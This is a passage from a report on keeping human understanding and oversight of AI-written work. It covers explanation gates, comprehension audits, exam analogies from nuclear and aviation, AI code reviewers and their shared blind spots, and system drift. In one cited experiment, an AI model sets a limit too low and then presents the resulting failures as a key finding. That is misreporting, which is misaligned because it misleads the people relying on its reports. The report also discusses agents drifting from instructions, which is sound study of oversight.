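The most demanding option is to work out part of the change by hand. In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) proposes that people new to a system derive and defend a limited piece of work without AI before they use AI on that part. People who already know the system would do this only for changes that could have wide effects, such as changes to shared services or customer data.

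Ginac includes experts because their knowledge can go out of date while they approve changes. In an invented example, an engineer who designed the safeguard against duplicate payments reviews and approves six months of AI-written changes. When customers are charged twice, she checks her safeguard first and finds it working. One of the changes had altered the information the safeguard receives, so each retry now looks like a new payment. She had read that change but had not worked out its consequences.

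Deriving work by hand is slow, and Ginac does not claim to have validated any of these proposals. Tools can reduce the amount of work done by hand. Claude Code's learning mode, for example, leaves short, important pieces of code for the developer to write, but according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), nobody has evaluated whether this improves understanding of the finished code.

### Which changes deserve a gate

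Requiring an explanation for every change would take a lot of time and invite the same approval fatigue as constant permission requests. If explanations take ten minutes on average, the hypothetical team with 600 changes a week would spend 100 hours a week on them. Requiring them for only the most important 5% of changes would take five hours.

A change should go through an explanation gate if a fault in it could do serious harm, a person might have to diagnose it quickly, and the tests do not cover everything the change must do. If any of these conditions is missing, a lighter check is usually enough.

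| Type of change | Example in software | Example in a claims office | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and easy to undo | Page layout | Wording of a reminder letter | Ordinary review |
| Routine, with good tests | A new report format | A new category of document | Written account |
| Effects visible within days | A faster search function | A new way to assign cases | Written prediction |
| Serious and hard to diagnose | Payment retries | Rules for refusing claims | Explanation gate |
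| Serious, in a system new to the person | Taking over a login system | Taking over fraud detection | Derive one part by hand, then explain the rest |

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that half already required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. *Vibe Coding* reports that Amazon went further during a 90-day "code safety reset", when it required two-person review and a formal documentation and approval step for changes to about 335 critical systems. But Ginac points out that adding a reviewer limits risk without showing that anyone understands the system. A gate tests that understanding directly, provided that the person who explains the change will also have to deal with its failure.

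The questions should vary and cover more than one kind of failure, because Sankaranarayanan's question closely matched the planted fault. For a change to the rules for refusing claims, a manager could ask which customers the new rule would treat differently, what it assumes about their documents, and how staff would notice if it refused the wrong people. The organisation would need to test these questions itself, since the evidence for the gate comes only from novice programmers.

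Several signs suggest that a gate has become a formality:

- Nearly everyone passes on the first attempt, within less time than it takes to read the change.
- Explanations start to resemble each other, or the agent's own summary.
- People divide changes into pieces small enough to escape the gate.
- Requests for exemptions rise whenever a deadline approaches.
- People who have just passed cannot answer a simple follow-up question from a colleague.

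Quick passes can also mean that people have learned to read the code before they accept it, so the follow-up question is the most informative of these signs. The organisation should also test the judge by submitting one explanation that belongs to a different change and another that an AI wrote from the code alone. If the judge passes the mismatched explanation, it needs replacing. Even the best judge will probably pass the AI's explanation, so for the most serious changes a colleague should ask the questions in person.

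## Examining a sample of finished work

An organisation can check whether a whole department still understands what it has built over the past year by choosing some finished work and having someone independent question the people responsible for it. An explanation gate can't show this because it tests one person on one change, just before the change goes into use. Bodkin and colleagues proposed this kind of comprehension audit in October 2026 for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Under their proposal, those companies would stop releases when a team fails.

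A comprehension audit examines what a team knows, whereas audits of AI companies usually examine products, documents or management procedures. The auditors select a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. It might be a new training dataset, or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution can include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, even if they wrote little or none of it.

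### From selection to meeting

The auditors need about as much expertise as the people they question. They first learn the company's systems, as a new technical employee would, and then follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer external auditors who work inside the company for a long period. These auditors need the access that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes at the second of its four assurance levels, where outside auditors spend months with a company and can interview its staff.

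Auditors can do a limited number of audits each period and choose most of the contributions they audit. They may pick one because it is important or new, or because the records suggest that nobody is watching closely. Besides reviewing code, they can read the logs of people's exchanges with agents, which show how precisely people specified the work, whether they questioned the agent, how long they looked at its output and whether they corrected its documentation. Nobody has tested whether these signs predict understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues stress that good figures do not prove understanding.

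Some contributions should be selected for audit at random, so that the results can show trends. Auditors can drop a contribution they chose themselves if they find good evidence that the team understands it or that little is at stake, and they then write a short report explaining why. They must audit every randomly selected contribution, because dropping some would bias the estimated failure rate.

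The auditors prepare without telling the team, reading the specifications, code, results and records of past decisions. They can use AI to navigate this material, but they have to understand the work well enough to lead the discussion themselves. They notify the team only once they are prepared, and the meeting follows too soon for anyone to learn the work from scratch. Each company would set its own notice period. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

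The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team decides who attends, but the auditors can call in anyone else who played a material part. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use software, including AI, to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors repeat answers back to check that they have understood, and ask further questions if an answer sounds rehearsed.

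At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no single person has to know everything. If an expert leaves, the people still building on their work get a limited time to learn it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

### Grades and their consequences

The depth of understanding that the auditors expect depends on the subject:

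| Subject | Depth required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and evidence of care |
| Why a trained AI model behaves as it does | No more than experts in general know |

The last row makes the standard achievable, because researchers cannot yet fully explain why large AI models behave as they do, and a team required to explain this would always fail. A team can reasonably be expected to explain the software it wrote or accepted and the choices it made.

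A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a less important gap by a deadline, or fail. It fails if it has one critical gap or shows a pattern of weak answers about an important part of the work. The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. It can also appeal to a review board, which oversees the auditors. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to prepare.

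After a failure, the company stops releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has dealt with the problem and the auditors have verified this. An executive takes responsibility for the repair. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

The halt gives managers a strong reason to care about understanding, but it also makes a wrong grade more harmful. A shared component may support the work of a dozen other teams, and the restrictions stay in force during an appeal. An organisation that adopts audits should therefore set a short deadline for deciding appeals.

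### A fictional audit

Bodkin et al. illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model wrote and they edited. In one, a team of five has built a tool that trains many versions of an AI model, scores them, and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. Colleagues reviewed every pull request, the automated tests passed, and reviews took no longer than usual. The auditors choose this tool because the team's output has tripled while review comments per line have fallen.

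The team leader describes the design well and gives a good reason for combining several measures into one score. An auditor then asks what happens when a training run stops early, and the leader answers that the tool leaves that run out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing measures with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore outrank finished ones on the basis of tests that were never done. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and the leader doesn't know.

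The team passes on design but fails on the behaviour of the code, so it fails overall. The tool may not promote any more models until the team has corrected the scoring, shown that it now understands the tool, and found out whether the tool ever promoted an unfinished run.

With a fixed list of questions, the auditor could easily have missed this fault, because the leader's first answers were good. The auditor also had to know enough to ask about unfinished runs. Because the case is invented, it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that real auditors would find such faults.

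In the other case, an engineer gets an odd test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer can list the possible causes, admits not knowing which was responsible, and can't justify excluding the first run. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues want to fail people only for not understanding their work, and to treat errors of scientific judgment separately, which also gives people less reason to hide mistakes. A pass therefore doesn't mean the work is good. The distinction between poor understanding and poor judgment will be hard to apply consistently, since many auditors would conclude that an engineer who can't justify a decision doesn't understand it.

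### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a fraction *f* of an organisation's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the results are independent of one another, *n* audits all end in a pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of contributions would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 25% would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance. These figures come from a table of sample sizes by Bodkin and colleagues, who assume that the auditors recognise every failure they examine.

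Real auditors will miss some failures. If they spot only half, each audit in the 10% example has a 5% chance of revealing one. The organisation then needs 45 audits, not 22, for the same 90% chance of finding at least one failure. With 22, its chance falls to 68%.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance if auditors spot every failure | Audits for a 90% chance if they spot half |
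|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 4,600 |

Even after 22 audits without a failure, the true failure rate could be nearly 13%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of audits gives a rough value for this upper limit. If the auditors spot only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 25%, so a quarter of the organisation's work could be poorly understood.

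A single failure is also hard to interpret. One failure in 22 audits is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%, so it justifies a closer look but not the conclusion that understanding has collapsed. Auditors can mistakenly fail a team that understands its work. If they did this in one audit out of 20, a company whose staff understood everything would still have a 68% chance of at least one failure in 22 audits.

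The formula assumes a large pool of work. If a department produced only 40 contributions in a year and four would fail, auditing 22 would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the four, because the sample covers more than half of the work. Departments can also differ greatly. If all the audits are in one department, a clean result gives no evidence about the others, so the sample should cover every department that matters.

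Random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they are very unlikely to catch a single rare disaster. If a company makes 1,000 contributions and one contains a catastrophic misunderstanding, 22 random audits have a 2.2% chance of including it. If such failures occur at a rate of one in 1,000, even perfect auditors would need to check about 2,300 contributions for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

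Auditors can improve their chances of finding a rare disaster by choosing the work that could do the most harm. But the failure rate among dangerous or suspicious contributions is a poor estimate of the rate for everything else, so Bodkin and colleagues want random and targeted audits reported separately. For the few systems where one misunderstanding would be intolerable, the organisation should test the people responsible every time, for example with an explanation gate.

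### What a pilot would cost

Bodkin and colleagues outline a pilot of 22 audits at one AI company. Two external auditors would spend two weeks learning the company's systems and then complete about two audits a week, so the pilot would take three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would need about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. Nearly all the staff time would be spent in 90-minute meetings, with four people at each.

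These estimates leave out the company's work to train the auditors and arrange their access. The pilot also would not halt any releases, but in a binding scheme the delays could be a far greater burden than the meetings. At 45 hours each, the 2,300 audits needed to find a one-in-a-thousand failure would take one full-time auditor about 50 years.

Bodkin and colleagues had not tried their proposal when they published it, and they describe their grading criteria as immature. No company or auditor appears to have reported a pilot by early December 2026.

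Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two auditors would grade each team separately, with a target of agreeing on at least 90% of the ratings. Agreement would show that the criteria are clear, but both auditors could still be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the problems.

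An organisation could resolve some of this doubt by planting failures, as it might among approval requests. A few teams could volunteer to present work they had only skimmed, without the auditors knowing which teams they were. The share of these teams that the auditors failed would give a rough detection rate for the sampling formula.

The proposal is designed for a few wealthy companies, and Bodkin and colleagues say it may be difficult to extend more widely. Over three months, 1,000 hours comes to almost 80 hours a week, more than the 50 that the hypothetical team of ten reviewers has for all its code review.

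A claims office could run a smaller version, in which an experienced colleague from another department questions a team about one of its automated rules. If half of the rules were poorly understood, four such audits a quarter would have a 94% chance of finding at least one failure in the first quarter. If only a tenth were, the chance would be 34% after one quarter and about 81% after a year, so a small programme would take longer to reveal a moderate problem than a severe one.

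### How reactor operators and pilots take their examinations

Some industries have long tested people's understanding of dangerous systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators, and its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* sets out the procedure. Operators take a written examination and a practical test in which they carry out or simulate individual tasks, and examiners ask follow-up questions to check their understanding. They can consult the plant's procedures and drawings but cannot get technical help from anyone else, and they must know certain emergency actions from memory. They also respond to events in a simulated control room as part of a crew.

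This test is more demanding than a comprehension audit, because operators have to act as well as explain. A team might describe perfectly how its payment system fails and still take an hour to shut it down. An organisation could add a planted fault or a rehearsed shutdown to the audit meeting.

In the simulator, examiners hold an operator responsible for a mistake even if a colleague corrects it, whereas a whole team can pass a comprehension audit if one member answers well. The audit's rule suits work where colleagues have time to consult each other, but anyone who may have to respond alone at night should take an individual test.

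Evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that independent examinations can raise standards. A 1987 rule required operators to pass an examination run by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) during each six-year licence. The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) reports that the share of operators who passed rose from 83% to 91% by the 1991 fiscal year. The NRC judged 10 of the first 79 company training programmes it evaluated unsatisfactory, compared with 6 of the next 120. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the examinations, because the NRC also changed its procedures in 1988 and the rule applied to every operator, which left no comparison group.

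Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect that the prospect of an audit will encourage people to understand their work. They cite an experiment with pilots by Mosier and colleagues, but imposing accountability made no significant difference in that experiment. The reactor results support their expectation somewhat better, though the operators could lose their licences.

In 1994 the NRC stopped examining every operator itself and began inspecting the examinations that the companies ran. In an earlier trial, NRC and company examiners had graded the same crews separately, and their results agreed. The NRC kept the right to examine operators if it lost confidence in a company.

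Two states objected to the change. Vermont said the NRC's own examinations had exposed an unsatisfactory training programme at the Vermont Yankee plant. Illinois doubted that companies would maintain their standards without periodic independent tests. The NRC replied that inspections would also have revealed the problems at Vermont Yankee.

The current US federal rule, published online in the eCFR, still requires operators to take a practical test every year as well as a written examination, and those who fail may have to retrain before they return to duty. To keep an active licence, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. This requirement protects against the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, whereas an audit can detect only some of the effects of that loss.

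The practical test for pilots in the United States also combines explanation and action, normally through an oral examination and a flight, according to CFI Notebook's *The Checkride*. SAFE, an association of flight instructors, shows examiners how to use one scenario for both parts, such as a trip to a wedding, and add complications along the way. Guidance for examiners on the safety website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, includes testing whether applicants can explain when an expectation becomes an assumption. The same question would suit someone who has just accepted an agent's work.

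Reactors and light aircraft rest on well-understood principles, and examiners can give many candidates similar tasks. AI research teams often produce something new, so auditors have to write new questions each time. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI systems are also less well understood than the systems in other licensed industries. Many of the rules in a claims office, by contrast, stay the same for years, so the office could build up a stock of questions and make each audit cheaper.

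### Can a team cram for an audit?

People who want to operate a reactor prepare openly for the licensing examination. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten candidates who took it in 2011 for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in a class that had started preparing nearly two years earlier. Such preparation does not weaken the examination, because the purpose is to produce competent operators.

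Cramming weakens a comprehension audit, which uses a few pieces of work to judge all the rest. A team that studies its system the night before may understand it by morning, but its result no longer indicates how well other teams understand their unaudited work. Nuclear companies commonly rearranged crews for the examination to bring together operators whose licences were about to expire, according to an industry representative quoted by the NRC. The examiners were then not seeing the crews that normally worked together.

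Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and the ban on AI-written answers. They also tell auditors to look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. These measures should prevent anyone from learning a large system from nothing, but a capable engineer can learn a lot about a small one in two days. Checking what somebody understood three months ago is even harder. The auditors would depend partly on people admitting that they learned an answer later, and an honest person could get a lower grade for saying so.

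It might be better to grade past and present understanding separately. If a payment system fails tonight, someone on duty needs to understand it. Whether the approvers understood it shows how well the approval process worked. A team that has since learned how the system works should not have to stop its releases, but the organisation should still find out why the work was approved without being understood.

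### Auditors who depend on the company

An internal auditor may come under pressure to approve a release that managers have already scheduled. An external auditor may depend on the company for income or for access to its models and data. Bodkin and colleagues propose an independent review board, regular rotation of auditors and rules against conflicts of interest. The strongest protection they suggest is a compulsory external audit in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

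They concede that auditors' independence is in doubt for now. Few organisations have the expertise to audit the leading AI developers, there are few such developers to hire them, and participation is mostly voluntary. An auditor that gives a client a failing assessment could therefore lose a large part of its own business.

Companies can also combine their own staff with outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares this arrangement with fully internal and fully outsourced auditing. A mixed team may be the most practical choice for a smaller organisation, because the insider already knows the systems and the outsider can report to the board without a manager's approval. As another safeguard, the NRC's experience suggests having outsiders separately grade some of the same audits and trusting the internal auditors only as long as the grades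 agree.

### Blame and competition

Audits could turn employees into scapegoats. Bodkin and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. An engineer who has to accept 20,000 lines a week from agents might fail an audit because of a workload somebody else set.

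In reply, they hold the team responsible as a group and assign the repair to an executive. The results must not affect performance reviews or lead to disciplinary action. Auditors should also make allowances for anxiety, disability and people who are not speaking their first language. These rules would help, but everyone in the meeting will know whose answer led to the halt. The audit report should therefore record how much work the team had to accept and how long it had, so that managers cannot treat an impossible workload as a personal failing.

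Competition threatens the whole scheme, because a company that pauses a release while its rivals continue has a reason to make the next audit easier. Bodkin and colleagues answer that companies also benefit from understanding their own systems, and that publishing results would make it harder for them to relax the standard quietly. Ultimately they favour regulations that bind all competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which suggests some momentum toward audits. That access would remove one of the main practical obstacles. But neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work, and a company that adopted such tests voluntarily could drop them after its first failure.

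## Handing part of the checking to machines

Reading, explaining and auditing all use people's time, and the hypothetical team with 600 changes a week has only 50 hours for review. Machines can take over part of the checking. Tests, type checks and formal proofs establish whether the work has a stated property. AI reviewers read the work and judge it as a colleague would, and they can be wrong.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What a person must still understand |
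|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gave the expected result in the cases tried | Whether those cases matter and the expected results are right |
| Type check | No part of the program receives the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number | Which mistakes the types cannot express (a price in the wrong currency is still a number) |
| Formal proof | The property holds in every case the proof covers | Whether it is the right property, and whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice |
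| AI review | A model found nothing it judged worth blocking | How often the model is wrong about this kind of work |

### Is it the right property?

A team could prove that its system never charges a customer twice for the same payment identifier. Customers could still be charged twice if each retry arrived with a new identifier, which is roughly what goes wrong in Ginac's invented example. Only someone who knows how retries work would see that the team had proved the wrong thing.

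Tests have the same weakness, and they also cover only the cases somebody tried. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real software problems with tests that people screened for fairness. A later project, SWE-ABS, added stricter tests for the same problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.6% of the agent-written fixes that had passed the original tests failed the stricter ones.

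Stricter tests can also reject acceptable patches. Shen and colleagues studied 55 patches they had classed as wrong, nearly all for failing a stricter test. They had an AI model compare those tests with the original requests. The model rated the tested behavior as not required by the request in 32 cases and as clearly required in only six.

Fixed checks and AI auditors tend to miss different faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested both on scientific results. The fixed check compared a report's numbers with the results file and the log behind them. It flagged all 49 cases where these disagreed, but none of the 25 where the same wrong result appeared in all three. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. On datasets with planted faults, fixed rules caught 92 of 140 faulty items, the AI auditor caught 65, and the two together caught 112.

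A claims office could divide the work in a similar way. Fixed rules can confirm that a payment is within the policy limit and that the accident happened while the customer was insured. An AI reviewer might flag a claim if the customer's story does not fit the repair bill.

### Certain before people understand it

A computer can check a mathematical proof even if an AI wrote it. Lean, a program that mathematicians use to check proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it.

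Lean can check a proof that no mathematician has followed. If it accepts a long AI-written proof, people can be certain that the theorem is true before they understand why. They still have to understand the theorem's statement and check that the definitions given to Lean match what mathematicians mean by the same terms. Definitions are usually far shorter than a proof, so this takes much less work than reading the whole argument.

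Few people could state everything a payment system must do as exactly as mathematicians can state what they want to prove, so formal proof is more useful for checking narrow properties of such a system. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a program called Z3 to prove that certain pieces of AI-written code had security holes. When asked to review the code, the models that had written it recognised 70 of 89 pieces as vulnerable. The models could evidently detect many of the holes they had created, but every piece in this test was vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged all code as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

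### What AI reviewers catch and miss

In June 2026 Anthropic reported from a retrospective test that its automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on its chat website, claude.ai, if it had examined every change. The safeguards in place at the time had missed these bugs, so this would have been a real improvement, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

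The retrospective covers only bugs that caused known incidents. Anthropic's account gives no false alarm rate, and a retrospective cannot show whether busy engineers would have acted on the warnings. Engineers wrote the faulty code themselves, so the result may not apply to faults in code that Claude writes.

When researchers know which work is faulty, they can measure both misses and false alarms. Shen and colleagues gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches to review for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. More effort helped, and Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort but 45% at high effort, which cost about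 12 cents per review.

Some of those accepted patches may have been adequate, given the doubts about the stricter tests. But Shen's company makes a tool that relies on AI review, so it had no obvious interest in finding that no setting reliably blocked bad patches.

Dong's AI auditor flagged only 11% of faulty short programs in a single reading and 30% in at least one of eight readings. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56, though it may also have raised more false alarms. On scientific code, asking it to judge one step rather than the whole problem lowered the false alarm rate from 69% to 36%, but also lowered the share of faulty programs it flagged from 88% to 73%.

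| Source | Work reviewed | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Django patches, largest model at high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Django patches, smallest model at low effort | 22% | 6% |
| Dong | Short programs, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Dong | Steps of scientific code, eight readings | 73% | 36% |
| Dong | Datasets | 46% | 3% |

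These rates vary too much for an organisation to rely on one from another study. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because most work is correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates that if 10% of programs are faulty, between 35% and 59% of the programs an AI reviewer rejects would be correct, depending on how one judges correctness.

Suppose 60 of the hypothetical team's 600 weekly changes pass their tests but are faulty. At the rates in the table's first row, the reviewer would flag about 33 of the faulty changes and 31 of the good ones. Reading all 64 would take 16 of the team's 50 hours. If the team read 64 changes at random instead, about six would be faulty.

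But the AI would accept another 27 faulty changes among the 536 it let through. The review would cut the share of faulty changes from 10% to 5% among those accepted, so it is useful for deciding what to read first but doesn't justify leaving the rest unread. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 35 correct patches. The true number of good changes flagged each week could plausibly be from 9 to 100.

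### What developers do with the comments

The largest field study here, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 54,713 comments that AI agents left on 341 open-source Python projects. Project members had marked 73% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. The paper cites an earlier study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved.

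Developers can resolve a code review comment without fixing the fault it describes. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between closing a discussion, applying a suggested edit and fixing the problem. Developers were most likely to resolve comments that included a code change, possibly as much because the change was easy to apply as because the comment had merit.

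An unresolved comment is not necessarily a false alarm. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. The developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them, said the code was intentional in 112, and said the AI was wrong in 67. Fewer than 7% of unresolved comments received any reply, so these counts do not give a false alarm rate for all unresolved comments.

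In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 35% said they encountered inaccurate comments that often. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. One interviewee described comments that made no sense but sounded plausible, so people followed them and introduced new problems.

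AI reviewers can also make checks that people would skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When an AI review pointed out an apparent error that undermined a paper's main data, one scientist commented, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". Such remarks show that AI review can add something in science, but not how often it does.

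### When writer and reviewer share a blind spot

A second check is worth having, but it is much less useful than its own miss rate suggests if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get through both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second check instead misses half of what the first missed, 10% get through (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10).

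*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured this overlap with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85. Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if they had missed errors independently. Models from different developers therefore shared some blind spots, though fewer than two copies of the same model did.

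GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. These figures also come from one of the more favourable combinations of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Errors also overlap outside software. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to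 0.3 between human forecasters.

One possible remedy is to give the AI reviewer a written specification. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. This is plausible, but in Song's experiment the strongest reviewer did about equally well with and without the original request.

Models may also judge their own work too generously, which matters because that work still contains mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. An earlier Epoch report, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the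 models it was testing.

AI models appear to favour their own work only modestly, if at all. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) surveys the evidence and describes the effect as real but small, varied and mostly a matter of style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over code from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, 75% of the time, but two other models judging the same pairs also chose Claude's code 63–64% of the time. Much of Claude's preference was for code with written documentation, and no significant favouritism remained once the researchers made the style uniform. When three AI agents scored 117 AI-written papers for *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), differences in how harshly they marked mattered more than any favouritism towards their own papers.

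Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated a patch as more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work in the conversation than when they saw it in a new one. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect. Starting a new session for the review is therefore an easy precaution for an organisation to take, although the benefit in Song's experiment was too small to distinguish from chance.

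A team can measure how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting faults and giving them to both. If the first reviewer misses 20 out of 100, the team can count how many of those 20 the second catches. Catching 16 would fit independent checks with a 20% miss rate, and catching 10 would fit the worse case above. Twenty missed faults are too few to tell these cases apart reliably, so the team would need to plant several hundred in all. It should also count false alarms, which accumulate with each reviewer. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three groups of models, the combined readings caught 48% of faulty programs but flagged 36% of correct ones.

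### Should people stop reviewing code?

Some companies have already decided to hand part of the checking to machines. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also name OpenAI among the companies that have built software with little or no human involvement.

There is a serious case for handing part of the checking to machines. Human reviewers are slow, and miss a lot, as Anthropic's paid testers and the participants in *The Comprehension Gap* did. Tests run the same way on every change, and an AI review costs cents. When automated review overtook human review at the company that He and colleagues studied, they saw no sudden drop in quality. An hour spent writing a better test can also protect every later change, rather than just the one a reviewer could read in that time.

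The opposing view is that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone shows it is good enough. OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer operating system project, require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues report that the two organisations' guidelines cite security and the need for human responsibility. The measurements above support this caution, since even the best reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

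Review also helps people keep up with a system as it changes. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees called it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". The survey results were more mixed, with 43% agreeing that review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the code and 38% disagreeing.

Human review needs to be proven adequate too. Nobody has shown that a tired person with 5 minutes per change is a good enough reviewer, and Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. A team could stop reading every line and still maintain its understanding in other ways, such as explanation gates and practice repairs. A team that relies only on passing tests has no other way to maintain that understanding, so by this report's definition it has given up part of its oversight even if the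 software works.

A randomised trial could settle much of the disagreement about faults. A company would choose changes of moderate risk and send half of them, at random, through tests and AI review alone. The other half would also get a human review. Over the next year, staff who did not know which changes people had reviewed would trace serious faults to their sources.

If human review reduced the share of changes with a serious fault from 3% to 2%, the trial would need about 3,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hypothetical team produces that many in 13 weeks. Detecting a reduction from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500 changes in each group, or a year and a half of the team's output.

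A study of the effect on understanding would have to compare whole teams, because people who still read half the changes would stay familiar with the system. Some teams would stop reading code for six months while similar teams continued. Both groups would then have to find the cause of a planted failure without an AI's diagnosis.

If the teams that stopped reading had as few serious faults as the other teams and recovered as quickly, there would be little reason to keep human review for that kind of work. If they had as few serious faults but recovered more slowly, they would need some way to maintain their understanding, though not necessarily line-by-line review. A higher number of serious faults would be a reason to keep human reviewers until the automated checks improve. A claims office would need its own trial, because machines can test fewer properties of its work and many of its wrong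 decisions are never discovered.

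## Finding drift in systems already running

Code review, explanation gates and AI reviewers mostly examine work before it goes into use. A system that passes all these checks can still drift later. To find drift, people have to compare the running system, and the way staff use it, with what its owners originally approved.

### Four kinds of drift

Four different things can move, and a check that detects one kind of movement may miss the others.

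| What moves | Example in software | Example in a claims office | Why a review of single changes misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Attackers learn to get past an old fraud filter | Repair costs rise above a fixed limit for automatic payment | Nobody has changed the system, so there is nothing to review |
| The design | Hundreds of small edits bypass the intended structure | Exceptions pile up in the rules for refusing claims | Each edit looks reasonable beside the previous version |
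| An agent's behaviour during a long task | An agent stops following an instruction after many steps | An agent in a long dispute gradually gives in to the customer | The reviewer sees the result but few of the steps |
| People's practice | Staff approve urgent changes and read them later | Handlers stop phoning customers before refusing a claim | The written procedure stays the same |

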